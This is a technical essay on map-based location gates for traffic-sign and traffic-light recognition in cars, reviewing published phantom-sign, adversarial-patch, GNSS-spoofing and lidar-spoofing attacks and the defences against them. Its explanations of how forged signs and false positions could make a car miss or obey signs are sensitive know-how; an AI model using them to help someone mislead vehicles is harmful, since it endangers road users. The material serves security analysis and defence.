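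The *alert limit* is the largest error the application can safely tolerate. If the protection level rises above it, the system must stop relying on the position. In *Tight Position Bounding for Automotive Integrity*, Julien, Bryant and colleagues expect alert limits of 0.5 to 10 m for most uses in cars, with a warning within about a second.

A location gate could set its radius to the protection level plus an allowance for errors in the map and camera. If the designer wants the gate to exclude at least half of a road with stop signs every 100 m, the radius can be at most 25 m. If the allowance is 10 m, the alert limit is 15 m. Whenever the protection level is above that limit, the software would turn off the distance check and rely on the camera and coarser checks, such as the direction the sign faces. The car would then stop for real signs despite the bad position, but it might also stop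 for the billboard.

Julien and colleagues, most of whom work for the receiver maker u-blox, calculate the limit in three stages:

1. The software compares how the signals change over a few seconds and discards those that don't fit the rest, since these are probably reflections. If too many are bad, it reports no position at all, just as it would in a tunnel.
2. It assigns each remaining measurement an error distribution that depends on the quality of the signal. For the measured distances, this distribution has thicker tails than the normal one.
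3. It calculates how probable each possible position is, and sets the limits so that they enclose the required share of the probability.

The first-stage comparison works only while the car is moving, because reflected signals look consistent when the receiver is stationary, so the software discards all satellite measurements when the car is parked. In a queue at a junction, a gate would have to keep the last good position and use the wheel sensors to confirm that the car hasn't moved.

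An overconfident error model can also make a protection level unreliable. Julien and colleagues warn that any difference between the real and modelled errors could undermine the limits. Their method does avoid one cause of overconfidence, the wrong fixes that affect RTK positioning. Their software takes into account all the possible counts of whole wavelengths between satellite and receiver, rather than selecting one, and widens the limits if several are plausible.

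Such caution can keep the gate off most of the time in a deep street canyon. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026) reports a test in one, with 1,493 seconds of data. The software produced a valid protection level for 1,241 of those seconds, and the actual error never exceeded it. But the horizontal position met the requirements for operational use only 20.83% of the time, so a gate with the same requirements would have been off for about four-fifths of the test.

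The perfect record also does not rule out occasional failures. If the limit failed once every 400 seconds on average, a run of 1,241 seconds without a failure would still happen about one time in 20. The true failure rate could be even higher, because errors persist from one second to the next.

### Long, narrow gates

After map matching, most of the remaining position error lies along the road, so the gate can be long in that direction and narrow across it. *Local Integrity*, from the EU's space programme agency (EUSPA), describes elliptical protection levels, with separate limits along and across the car's direction of travel.

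With s = 15 m along the road and 3 m across it, the ellipse extends 56 m in each direction along the road and 11 m to either side. It has a fifth of the area of a circle of radius 56 m. It would reject a stop sign on a service road 20 m to the side, which the circle would accept.

The ellipse doesn't help with a billboard beside the car's own road, because it covers as much of that road as the circle does. It also makes a wrong choice of road more harmful. If map matching wrongly puts the car on the service road, the narrow gate will reject the real sign on the main road. The software should therefore widen the gate sideways when two roads are plausible.

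Identifying the road is much easier than identifying the lane. The production receiver that Reid and colleagues tested had a sideways error of less than 5 m 98.3% of the time, which is enough to identify most roads. Identifying a lane requires an error of less than 1.5 m, which the receiver achieved only 56.7% of the time.

### Published gate sizes

The Autoware Foundation publishes the settings for its open-source traffic-light software, *autoware_traffic_light_map_based_detector*. The software considers lights on the planned route or, without a route, lights within 200 m of the camera and 40 degrees of its direction. The default tolerances total half a metre in width, height and depth and one degree in each angle, with half of each allowed on either side. At 50 m, the search area extends only about 0.7 m to either side of the light. These settings suit a car that locates itself with a laser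 scanner and a detailed map, but would fail constantly with an ordinary satellite receiver.

Tang and colleagues describe the size of such search areas as "empirically determined", meaning that developers find it by trial. In their simulation of Baidu's Apollo, with the car 26 m from a red light, the software still found the light when the estimated position was 2 m too far to one side. When the error was 3 m, it lost the light in every run.

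The published distances for signs come from map-making. *Object Tracking and Geo-localization from Street Images* (2021) estimates sign positions with a median error of about 5 m and counts a sign as correctly located if its estimated position is within 15 m of the true one. If the errors were Gaussian, that limit would exclude about one correct sign in 500. In a street canyon with s = 15 m, position error alone would cause the dashcam software's 20 m threshold to reject 41% of real signs.

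*Negative Image for Sign Placement Detection* (Dannenbring, 2016), a patent from the map-maker HERE, uses the gate to reject detections instead of accepting them. The map stores places where cameras are known to detect signs that belong to another road, and the software ignores detections near those places. The patent does not fix the size of the ignored area, but suggests basing it on the size of the sign, the sensor, the speed at which the images were collected or the class of road.

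With this reversed gate, a wider area causes more false rejections. If the ignored area has a radius of 20 m and a real stop sign stands 30 m from its center, a position error of just over 10 m in the wrong direction is enough to make the system ignore the sign. The method suits a fixed nuisance such as the billboard that kept stopping Andy Weedman's Tesla, but it can't reject a forged sign in a new place.

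### Weighting by distance

A weighted rule avoids a sharp cut-off and lets the evidence fade with distance. The software multiplies the odds that a detection is the mapped sign, rather than a stray image, by

exp(−d² / 2s²) / (2πs²λ)

Here d is the distance between the detected and mapped signs, and λ is the average number of stray detections per square metre. With one stray detection per 10,000 m² (an invented figure), the multiplier is:

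| Distance from the mapped sign | s = 3 m | s = 15 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 177 | 7.1 |
| 12 m | 0.06 | 5.1 |
| 30 m | Practically 0 | 0.96 |
| 60 m | Practically 0 | 0.002 |

An accurate position gives strong evidence for or against the detection, but when the position is poor, the decision depends mostly on the camera. At 30 m with s = 15 m, the multiplier is almost 1, so the map has almost no influence. A fixed gate would accept the same detection if set at 32 m and reject it if set at 28 m.

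The formula doesn't allow for real signs that are missing from the map. A temporary stop sign 60 m from the nearest mapped one would get a multiplier near zero, however clearly the camera detected it. The designer has to set a lower limit on the multiplier, as Bahlmann and colleagues did with their factor of 0.7, but that limit also makes the system more likely to accept a forged sign.

The Oxford traffic-light test by Barnes and colleagues comes closest to a published comparison of gate sizes. It added between zero and 3.54 m of simulated position uncertainty, and the search region grew with it. If 3.54 m is a standard deviation, the region extended up to about 16 m from the predicted light, compared with less than 3 m for corrected satellite positioning.

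With each version set to find 99% of the lights, precision (the share of detections that were correct) generally fell as the region grew beyond that size. Weighting detections by distance never reduced precision and helped most when the position was uncertain. For finding a light and reading its colour, the improvement was up to 7% on the training route at the same time of day, and up to 15% later in the day or on a new route.

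These results support weighting over a simple cut-off, at least for traffic lights. Nobody appears to have published a similar test for stop signs, which would vary the gate radius and measure the position error as a car approaches real and misplaced signs.

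## What a location gate does against forged and hidden signs

An *appearing attack* makes a driver-assistance system detect a sign that isn't there, and a *hiding attack* makes it miss a real one. A location gate can help only against appearing attacks, because it only discards detections and can't recover a sign the camera missed.

### Where a forged sign still works

With a location gate, a forged stop sign works only near a mapped one. On the road with mapped stop signs every 100 m, a forged sign works along 22% of the road if the gate is 11 m and along all of it if the gate is 56 m.

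Those percentages describe accidental false detections better than deliberate attacks. A billboard stands wherever its owner had land, so a gate that accepts signs on 22% of the road will reject most billboards. An attacker, however, can find a real stop sign and place a forged one beside it. Protection against attacks then depends on how much harm a forged sign can do where the gate accepts signs.

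If the gate uses mapped signs and also checks which way the detected sign faces, a forged sign can do little harm when the radius is narrow. A forged stop sign 5 m from the real one makes the car stop roughly where it should stop anyway. With a 56 m radius, the forged sign can stand 50 m before the junction and make the car stop in the middle of the block. The software might then count the mapped stop as done and drive through the junction without stopping. To prevent that, it should require a stop at the junction itself, even if the car has already stopped earlier.

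A gate based on mapped junctions is much weaker. Suppose a main road has priority over a side street, and somebody puts up a forged stop sign at the junction, facing the main road. Even with no error in the position, the map or the camera, the gate accepts the sign, because a junction is a plausible place for one. The car then stops where the drivers behind don't expect it to.

The software can reject that forgery only if the map records that the main road has no stop sign here and the software gives the map priority over the camera. But it would then also ignore a real stop sign that the authorities put up there last week. Changing the radius can't fix this, because the new sign and the forged one stand in the same place.

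The number on a speed-limit sign is more useful than its position for detecting a forgery. A forged 90 on a street with a mapped limit of 30 is easy to reject, but a forged 30 on a road with a mapped limit of 50 looks like a roadworks limit. Bahlmann and colleagues' rules allow real limits to be lower than mapped ones but not higher, so they would keep the forged 30 as a candidate. A forger could therefore slow down a car that uses these rules but not speed it up.

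### Hidden signs need the map

The car responds to a real sign only if the camera detects it and the gate accepts it. Adding a gate can therefore make a response less likely but never more likely, whether or not anyone has tampered with the sign.

When the camera misses a sign, only a map sign that takes effect without a detection can replace it. A system that requires both the camera and the map to report a sign is hard to fool with a forgery, but an attacker can easily make it miss a real sign by hiding the sign from the camera.Ếf the system responds to either source, it can still apply a hidden sign that is on the map, but it also accepts every forgery the camera detects.

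A designer can combine the two by making the car stop at every mapped stop sign, whether or not it sees the sign, and applying stricter checks to detected signs that aren't on the map. Hiding a stop sign then works only if the map is missing that sign. This makes the car depend more on the map and its estimated position. Either can be wrong, and satellite positioning can also be forged.

### The phantom-sign experiments

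Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel ran the best-known tests of forged signs on commercial systems. They used *phantoms*, which are images of signs or people projected onto a surface or shown on a screen.

In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) used a drone-mounted projector to display a speed-limit sign in view of a Renault Captur fitted with a Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on camera unit that warns the driver but doesn't control the car. The unit displayed 90 km/h on a city street where the limit was 30. It could register a sign projected for only a tenth of a second.

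The unit ignored most of the made-up limits in the team's tests, but it displayed 69 as 60, 71 as 70 and 180 as 110, so it probably picked the most similar sign it could recognize. A simple road-class check would have rejected a 90 sign in a city. However, the unit relies on its camera to read signs, so its mistakes are weak evidence about cars that also have a map.

The team's first stop-sign test on a Tesla is weak evidence too. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* reports that the test used experimental stop-sign code, which the researchers had to enable by changing the car's configuration. Tesla declined to comment on a modified car, and the code later disappeared from its software. The researchers left the demonstration out of their paper.

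*Demo* reports a later test on newer Tesla hardware. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues put a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road to simulate a digital billboard. It played a McDonald's advertisement in which a stop sign appeared in one corner for half a second. A Tesla Model X driving on Autopilot detected the sign and stopped in the middle of the road.

According to Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, an image lasting 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, and 0.125 seconds was enough to fool the Mobileye unit. The project's web page, *Phantom of the ADAS* by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, also gives 0.125 seconds for the Tesla's stop sign, which may be a mix-up with the Mobileye figure.

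The campus test suggests that this software had no strict gate on mapped signs, since no map would include a sign shown on a television in the road. But the team doesn't give the distance to the nearest junction or real stop sign, and campuses tend to have many of both, so a gate with a 50 m radius might still have accepted the sign. It is also unclear whether the car ran released software or experimental code, which might have lacked checks that Tesla added later.

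The test is more informative about how the software settled disagreements between sensors. The car also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which measure depth, and Nassi and colleagues point out that it still treated the phantom as real, though the image had no depth. Ben Nassi suspected a "better safe than sorry" policy and, Ben-Gurion University reports, warned that a car would probably have some accidents if it ignored whatever its other sensors couldn't confirm. A location gate also ignores what another source, the map, can't confirm, so developers who let the camera overrule the radar would have had similar reasons to let it overrule the map.

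In *Tesla Model 3 Traffic Sign Recognition Tricked With Fake Signs*, Loveday (2020) reports that a British YouTube channel used fake signs to change a Model 3's speed limit and create false stopping points. He doesn't say where the signs stood, so the test can't show whether the car had a location gate.

A forged sign can also be on a moving vehicle. In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) attached a printed lottery advertisement to the back of a car to imitate an advert on a bus. They had changed one of the winning numbers from 35 to 30, and a Mobileye unit in the car behind displayed a limit of 30 km/h. The unit also read a 50 that was in the original advertisement, so such misreadings can happen without an attacker.

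A gate works poorly against a sign on a vehicle, because the vehicle carries the sign past one mapped sign after another. At 50 km/h, the vehicle spends about 1.6 seconds inside each 11 m gate, far longer than the tenth of a second that the Mobileye unit needed. Comparing the number on the sign with the mapped limit would help, and so would checking that the sign stays in one place as the car approaches, as a real sign does. The software can check this with wheel speed and the camera, without knowing where the car is on the map.

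### Four cars on a car park roof

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest test on production cars, which covers hiding attacks. The team, from the University of California, Irvine, presented the paper at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They tested four popular models from 2023 and 2024, and agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which result belonged to which car. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both.

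The team reproduced three published attacks, which use printed patches on a real sign to stop software from recognising it. They designed a version of each attack against each of two publicly available detectors, then tried the six resulting attacks on the cars, whose software they couldn't inspect. They tested each one on five combinations of car and sign type, for a total of 30 tests with three runs each. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

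Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked. Both made the same car miss a stop sign in all three runs. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against detectors the attacks were not designed for.

With only three runs per combination, an attack that works 60% of the time would still fail every run in about 6% of cases, so some of the 28 failures may be moderately effective attacks. The overall rate is more reliable than the result for any one combination.

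For safety, the team ran the tests on the roof of an empty car park, using signs that they had put up for the day and that no map could contain. When the signs carried no patches, every car displayed them in every run. A gate that accepted only mapped signs would have rejected them all.

That is evidence against a strict gate in these four cars, but it doesn't rule out a loose one. Streets near a car park may well have stop signs and 25 mph limits, the two kinds of sign in the test. If the gate compares only horizontal positions, a sign on the roof could match one on the street below. A fixed radius of 50 m might be wide enough to include the street sign. A radius that scales with the estimated position error probably wouldn't be, because an open roof has a good view of the satellites and the error there should be small.

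Two other designs would fit the results. The software might switch the gate off when it can't match the car to any mapped road, which would be sensible in a car park. Or it might show the driver every detected sign and apply a gate only before braking. Wang and colleagues recorded what the cars displayed, not whether they braked. Repeating the test with unpatched signs on a closed but mapped road, far from any similar sign, would rule out most of these explanations.

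The team also surveyed websites and manuals for the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. They found that 13 use front cameras to recognize signs. For 12 of those, they found no evidence that the system combines the camera with another source such as GPS or a map. The 12 include all the brands they tested.

That count of 13 looks too high because it includes Tesla, GMC and Nissan. Tesla's manual mentions GPS and map data for stop signs, and Jalopnik reports that General Motors, which owns GMC, and some Nissan models combine the camera with navigation data for speed limits. A manual that mentions only a camera is weak evidence that the car uses nothing else, although the results on the roof also suggest this.

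### Why memory helps the forger

While investigating why so many attacks failed, the Irvine team found that most of the cars keep signs in memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. In every run, three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking usually drops an object within three seconds. The team calls this behavior *spatial memorization* because the car remembers the sign until it has passed the sign's position, however long that takes.

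A car with this kind of memory must be estimating where the sign stands, at least relative to itself. A gate centred on a mapped sign compares that estimated position with the mapped one, so it also needs a map, which the memory does not.

The car remembers a sign after detecting it once. This makes signs harder to hide, because the attack has to work during the whole approach. It also makes them easier to forge, because a forged sign has to fool the camera only once.

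Wang and colleagues turn this into two formulas. Suppose the camera can detect a sign from distance d, the car travels at speed v, and the software needs time t to memorize a sign. The approach then offers

m = d / (v × t)

separate chances to memorize it. The team divides the approach into n equal stretches and measures fᵢ, the share of camera images in stretch i in which the attack works. The success rates for a whole approach are

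P(hiding) = f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n)

P(appearing) = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(m/n) × (1 − f₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(m/n)

The exponent m/n is the number of chances in each stretch. If the attack works equally well at every distance, the formulas simplify to fᵐ and 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. With five chances and a 50% success rate at each, a hiding attack succeeds in 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, of approaches, and an appearing attack succeeds in 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%.

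The effect on published attacks is large. One hiding attack fooled the detector it was designed for in 56.8% of images, but by the formula it would succeed in only 6.6% of approaches. Another earlier paper proposed both a hiding attack and an appearing attack. By the formulas, the hiding attack would succeed 12.4% of the time and the appearing attack 64.2% of the time against detectors they were not designed for.

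The formulas assume that the chances are independent, which probably exaggerates the gap, because the same patch in the same light tends to give the same result each time. If all five chances always had the same outcome, both attacks would succeed 50% of the time. The dependence may be strong, because in the road tests each of the 30 combinations gave the same result in all three runs.

The low speed of the rooftop tests also made signs harder to hide. The team drove at 5 mph, the car park's limit. A car that can detect a sign from 30 m and needs one second to memorize it gets about 13 chances to do so at 5 mph but only about two at 30 mph. By the team's formula, an attack that works 80% of the time at each chance would hide the sign in 5% of approaches at 5 mph and 61% at 30 mph. The 6.67% figure may therefore understate the danger at normal speeds.

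### Forged signs that people overlook

The Irvine team didn't try appearing attacks on its cars, but two of its members did so later with other researchers. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures that software recognises as a particular sign but that look to people like a logo or street art. Of 121 people, 21% took such a picture for a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one.

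The team drove cars from two leading brands past the pictures, ten times for each arrangement. One picture imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign and the other a children-crossing sign. Because of the memory effect, the team moved each car away and cleared its memory between runs. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of the runs.

A location check might well have caught the first picture, since few roads have a limit of 5 km/h. Unless the test took place somewhere like a car park, where that limit is plausible, the car either had no such check or gave the map too little weight. The children-crossing sign is harder to judge, because many maps may not record warning signs.

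The team didn't test a forged stop sign on the cars because one of them doesn't recognise stop signs. In a driving simulator, a generated stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three earlier kinds of forgery never made it stop. The team attributes the difference to the software detecting the generated sign from farther away, early enough to act on it.

Outdoors, the generated stop sign fooled a detector in 85.4% of images on a sunny day but only 47.8% at night. In a car that remembers signs, the lower rate at night would hardly protect the driver, because the Irvine formula gives a 96% chance that the sign fools the detector at least once in five tries.

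### Adding the gate to the formula

A forged sign has to fool the camera and stand where the gate is open. If g is the chance that the gate accepts a sign at that spot, the forgery succeeds with probability

g × [1 − (1 − f)ᵐ]

If a forged stop sign is placed at a random point on a road with mapped stop signs every 100 m, g is the share of the road that the gates cover. With five chances at 50% each, the forged sign succeeds 21% of the time with an 11 m gate, 62% with a 32 m gate and 96.9% with a 56 m gate.

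Position errors change g at any particular spot. Suppose the forgery stands 40 m before the only mapped stop sign nearby, map matching has removed the error across the road, and the error along it is Gaussian with standard deviation s. Ignoring map and camera errors, the forgery's success rate is:

| Gate radius | s = 3 m | s = 15 m |
|---|---|---|
| 11 m | Practically 0 | 2.5% |
| 32 m | 0.4% | 29% |
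| 56 m | 96.9% | 83% |

The gate's radius makes far more difference than anything the forger does to the picture. On an open road with f at 50%, widening the gate from 32 to 56 m raises the figure from 0.4% to 96.9%. Raising f to 90% at 56 m would increase it only to almost 100%.

Multiplying by g assumes that the gate stays either open or shut for the whole approach. That is roughly true when the position error changes slowly. If the estimated position jumps, the gate may open for a moment, and a car with a sign memory may then keep the forgery. For a gate that is open 22% of the time, independently at each of the five chances, the success rate is 1 − (1 − 0.22 × 0.5)⁵, or 44%, about twice the 21% above. The software should therefore check the gate again just before the car acts, as well as when it first stores the sign.

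By the same arithmetic, a hiding attack adds little where the gate is too narrow. In a street canyon with s = 15 m, an 11 m gate rejects 76% of real stop signs without any attacker. A hiding attack with a 50% success rate at each of five chances raises the share of missed signs to 77%.

### Checks that don't need a position

Some tests use only the image. The Ben-Gurion team built a phantom detector, GhostBusters, from four small neural networks that separately analyze the sign's light, surface, apparent depth and surroundings. A sign projected onto a tree, for example, has leaves for a surface. The network that analyzes surroundings is a kind of location check, since it uses the picture to assess whether a sign belongs there. Nassi and colleagues report that the combination caught 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real signs in their test.

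GhostBusters addresses projections and screens. A forged metal sign on a roadside post reflects light and is positioned like a real one, so it should pass all four tests. Charlie Miller, then at the self-driving company Cruise, told the magazine WIRED that the billboard would not have fooled laser scanners, but Nassi and colleagues note that a scanner would still accept a solid counterfeit.

Generated pictures are harder to filter out. Ma and colleagues tried three programs that look for suspicious patches in an image. The most cautious one kept detection of genuine signs at 97% but let through 83% of the attacks. The most aggressive one let through 44% of the attacks but cut detection of genuine signs to 4%. In a car that has to stop at junctions, missing that many genuine signs would do more harm than the forgeries. A fourth program, which checks whether the picture's meaning fits the detected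 sign, caught the pictures without text but missed some that contained it.

A digital signature could deal with solid forgeries as well. In 2019, Nassi and colleagues proposed that each sign carry a QR code stating its type and coordinates, signed with a secret key. The car would check the signature with the matching public key. A forger can't sign a new message without the secret key, but can copy a genuine sign, including its code, and put the copy somewhere else.

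That is why the code contains coordinates. The car has to compare them with its own position, so it still needs a gate with a radius, and false satellite signals can still mislead it. But the signature removes the dependence on the map. A road crew could put up a signed temporary stop sign, and the car would accept it at once, even though no map shows it. The same team also proposed a sign database that drivers would update through an app such as Waze, but this would keep the dependence on a map and add the risk of false reports.

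Reading the code in time is a practical obstacle. Suppose the code is 30 cm wide with 40 small squares along each side, and the camera has 40 pixels per degree and needs two pixels per square. The car could then read the code from about 9 m. That is enough for displaying a speed limit, but a car braking gently from 50 km/h for a stop sign needs 32 m. A code readable at that distance would be 1.1 m wide, larger than most stop signs. A radio transmitter on the sign could send the same signed message to cars farther away, but it would cost more and the radio link would need protection.

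The changeover would be harder still. As long as most real signs have no code, a car can't ignore signs without one, so a forger can leave the code off. Once every sign has a code, the signature would make signs harder to forge but also easier to hide, because the car would reject a real sign if its code were damaged or covered by dirt or snow.

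## When the position or the map is wrong

A location gate makes the car's response to a sign depend on the car's estimated position. Anyone who can falsify that estimate can change which signs the car obeys without touching a sign or the camera. One method is GNSS spoofing, in which a transmitter broadcasts false satellite signals that make the receiver compute a wrong position.

Suppose a billboard with a picture of a stop sign stands 40 m before a junction's mapped stop sign, and the gate has a radius of 11 m. False signals move the car's estimated position 40 m forward along the road. The camera works perfectly, but the software now places the picture where the map has the real sign, and the real sign 40 m beyond that, so the gate accepts the picture and rejects the real sign. If the picture is a forgery with a 50% chance of fooling the camera on each of five attempts, the false position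 raises its chance of succeeding at least once from practically zero to about 97%.

A gate that adjusts its radius to the receiver's own uncertainty doesn't solve the problem of false satellite signals. Reflections from buildings often make the measured distances disagree, which the receiver can detect. But Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues (2026), in *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*, point out that a sophisticated attacker can produce measurements consistent enough to pass the receiver's checks. The receiver may then report a small uncertainty around a false position, so the gate stays narrow.

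Jamming, a cruder attack, drowns out the satellite signals with radio noise, so the receiver has a poor position or none. The designer has to decide what the gate does when this happens. For stop signs, accepting every sign is better than rejecting every sign. Accepting them lets a forged sign work anywhere on the road, but the car is no worse off than one without a gate. Rejecting them would let a jammer make the car miss real stop signs.

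### A three-metre error at a traffic light

In 2021, Tang and colleagues tested how a false position affects traffic-light detection. They ran Baidu's Apollo 5.0 in a driving simulator, on a two-lane road with several junctions. The light was red at the first junction and green at the next. With a correct position, the car always stopped at the red light. They then shifted the car's satellite-based position sideways as it approached, and ran each setting five times.

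| Sideways error | Light the software found | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 m | The red light at the first junction | Stopped correctly |
| 3 m | The green light at the next junction, in every run | Ran the red light |
| Between 3 and 4.5 m | The next junction's green light, in at least 80% of runs | Usually ran the red light |
| More than 4.5 m | None | Stopped |

A larger position error was safer than a moderate one, but it caused needless stops. When the team made the first light green and shifted the position by 5 m, the car found no light and stopped in every run.

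Apollo searches for a light only in a region around the light's predicted place in the image. The car was 26 m from the red light when the error began. At that distance, an error of 2 m moves the region by 4.4 degrees, and 3 m moves it by 6.6 degrees. At some error between 2 m and 3 m, the red light fell outside the region, while the green light farther down the road was still inside.

A wider region would still have contained the red light at an error of 3 m, but it would also have included the green light more often, leaving the software to choose between them. A much narrower region, like Autoware's default, would have lost the red light at an error of less than a metre. It would then usually have contained no light, and a car that responds as Apollo does would have stopped whether the light was red or green.

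The size of the light could help the software choose. If the next junction were 50 m farther on, its light would appear only about a third of the size expected from the map for the nearer one. Software that compares sizes, as the University of Toronto's does, could have rejected the green light on that basis.

The test covered one system in one simulated setting, and five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 55%. The team fed the false position directly into the software, so they didn't test whether a real transmitter could hold a moving car's position at a steady 3 m offset. The timing of the error also mattered. If it began too late, the car had already decided to stop, and if it began too early, the car could steer off the road while correcting a deviation that didn't exist.

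The simulation's most important limit is that the car located itself by satellite alone, whereas Apollo, like most driverless cars, normally combines satellite positions with lidar. A car that relies on satellites alone also has a simpler weakness, because the map does not prompt its software to look for traffic lights if the false position is on a road with none mapped.

### What false signals have done to real cars

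In 2019, the sensor-security company Regulus Cyber road-tested a Tesla Model 3 with Navigate on Autopilot, a function that can take motorway exits. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Tesla Model S and Model 3 Prove Vulnerable to GPS Spoofing Attacks*, the car was three miles from its planned exit when false GPS signals began. It reacted as if the exit were 500 feet away, slowing abruptly, signalling and turning sharply off the main road. The driver took over at once but couldn't keep the car on the road.

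Regulus had a commercial interest in a striking result, and the software it tested is now seven years old. Tesla had told the company that spoofing had minimal effects on its cars and posed no safety risk, but it was responding to an earlier test without Autopilot. If the account is right, the estimated position was enough to start a manoeuvre, although the camera presumably detected no exit.

Curtis Kexiong Zeng, who had studied spoofing of car navigation, told Carrier Management (2019) that the danger depends on which manoeuvres a car can make from its GPS position without the driver taking part. By that standard, a false position is much less dangerous when the position check only affects a speed display than when it can keep the car from braking.

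Norwegian authorities have since organised open tests in which companies expose their equipment to jamming and spoofing. Levin, an engineer at the Norwegian road authority, reports in *Jammertest* that all three vehicles in the 2021 test lost their position when jammed and accepted false positions when spoofed, and that only one warned its driver. He lists intelligent speed assistance among the functions that can depend on satellite positions, but gives no example of a wrong speed limit from the tests.

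In the next year's test, described in the Norwegian Communications Authority's *Jammertest 2022* (2023), the map displays in cars parked on flat ground showed them driving around on nearby mountain peaks. A comparison with the wheel sensors should have exposed the error, because the wheels weren't turning. When the cars started to move, the map display jerked as the systems tried to correct the position, and some systems then went back to the false route.

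That report also found that some receivers kept giving a position under jamming, but it was tens of kilometres off. Some receivers recovered almost immediately, others took several minutes, and some had to be restarted. A car's gate could therefore reject real signs long after the car had left the area of interference.

Wars now expose far more drivers to false positions than tests do. Dawn's *Ships on land and cars in the sea* (2026) reports that during the Iran war in March 2026, phones in the United Arab Emirates showed people at sea or in cities hundreds of kilometres away. One driver in Dubai gave up on her map and used road signs to work out where she was. In the Los Angeles Times' *Israel’s ‘GPS spoofing’ tricks missiles, but also commercial airplanes, dating apps* (2024), a business said spoofing had affected 80% of its drivers.

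The interference also affects roads outside war zones. Auto Świat's *Coraz częstsze problemy z GPS w Polsce. Specjaliści nie mają dobrych wieści* describes a reporter's drive from northern Poland to Warsaw in September 2026, during which the car's on-screen map showed the car beside the road and at times in the middle of a field. Criminals also use interference to steal cargo on American highways, as RNTF's *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026) reports.

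Suspected interference sometimes has a different cause. The Finnish agency Traficom received five reports of ground-level interference in one year and found another cause in every case, although its own monitoring regularly detects small jammers.

None of these reports describes a car that showed a wrong speed limit or missed a sign because of a false position. Most concern phone navigation, which lacks a car's wheel sensors. A sign error caused by a false position would also be hard to recognise, since a driver who sees a wrong limit can't tell whether the camera, the map or the position caused it.

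If the reported position is out at sea, the software can switch the gate off because no mapped road is nearby. Without that rule, a hard gate would reject every sign. An error of hundreds of kilometres could also cause the country filter that Thatcham's engineer recommended to apply another country's list of legal limits. Smaller errors that leave the car on a plausible road are harder to catch.

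### Adding lidar

Autogo, which runs driverless taxis in Abu Dhabi, says its cars compare satellite positions with camera and lidar data, discard false signals and continue on the remaining sensors (*How Abu Dhabi's autonomous taxis navigate GPS glitches to ensure safe travels*, The National, 2026). The company gave no error figures. This comparison should easily catch a false position that places the car at sea, but it may not catch a gradual shift. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work in which false satellite signals moved a combined satellite and lidar position by as much as 10 m.

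Attackers can also target the lidar. A strong roadside laser can erase part of the scan or add a wall that isn't there. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) used this method to mislead a moving vehicle in real-world tests. The position error exceeded 4.2 m with each of three popular localization programs. That is more than the 3 m error that made the simulated Apollo run a red light, and nearly three times the tolerance that Possatti and colleagues used around a mapped light.

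The three programs relied on lidar alone, with no satellite or inertial sensors to check it against. The team assumed a vehicle on a fixed route, such as a driverless bus. Their method works best in open areas, where the objects that determine the car's position lie mostly in one direction. Among buildings, the undisturbed part of the scan is usually enough to keep the position accurate. Lidar and satellite positioning therefore complement each other against deliberate errors as well as natural ones.

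If a car steers by its map position, a large sideways error would probably show in its steering before it reached a sign. Nagata and colleagues cite 0.29 m as the deviation that takes a car to the lane line on a local road. On a straight road, an error in the direction of travel does not affect the steering, so it is harder to notice. It is also the error that matters most when the system decides whether a stop sign applies.

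Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and traced how an error has to pass from one part of the system to the next before it changes what the vehicle does. They stress that fooling one component doesn't guarantee harm. With a stop-sign gate, the position error has to go undetected when compared with other sensors, exceed the gate radius and last for the whole approach. The driver and any other safeguard also have to fail. The Apollo simulation didn't test the first of these conditions, because the car had no other position sensor.

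The review excludes systems in which a single neural network handles everything from the sensors to the driving decision. If Tesla's newer software works that way, an error might spread through it differently.

### Detecting a false position

Aldeen and colleagues' own detector uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to describe what the car is doing based on the front camera, speed, acceleration and turning rate. The software compares this description with the movement that the satellite positions imply. It reports spoofing if the two contradict each other, for example if the camera shows a right turn and the satellite track shows a left one.

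The team recorded real drives in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, and altered the satellite-derived positions afterwards. Their trained model had an F1 score, which falls with both missed attacks and false alarms, of 94 to 95%. The same kind of model without the training scored 23 to 32%. The trained model detected every false turn and every case in which a stationary car appeared to move. Its accuracy was lower, at 88 to 93%, when the reported position froze while the car drove on.

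That last case is the most relevant to a stop sign. As the estimated position falls behind the car, the software places the real sign increasingly short of its mapped position, until the gate rejects it. The detector works on four-second stretches of driving. At 50 mph, a car covers about 90 m in that time, slightly more than its 83 m stopping distance, so a warning might come only after the car should have started to brake.

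Aldeen and colleagues also exclude attacks that leave the apparent manoeuvre unchanged. If a car is driving straight, an attack that shifts its apparent position 3 m to the left, or 20 m farther along the same straight road, would probably raise no alarm. Errors like these move an image region or a narrow gate off its target.

Wheel sensors can catch a sudden 20 m jump in the satellite position, but they are less useful when the error builds slowly. Dead reckoning in the Wheel-GINS test drifted by up to 0.6% of the distance travelled. At that rate, a car that had used only its wheel sensors and gyroscope for 3 km could be off by 18 m, so it could hardly show that a satellite position 20 m away was wrong.

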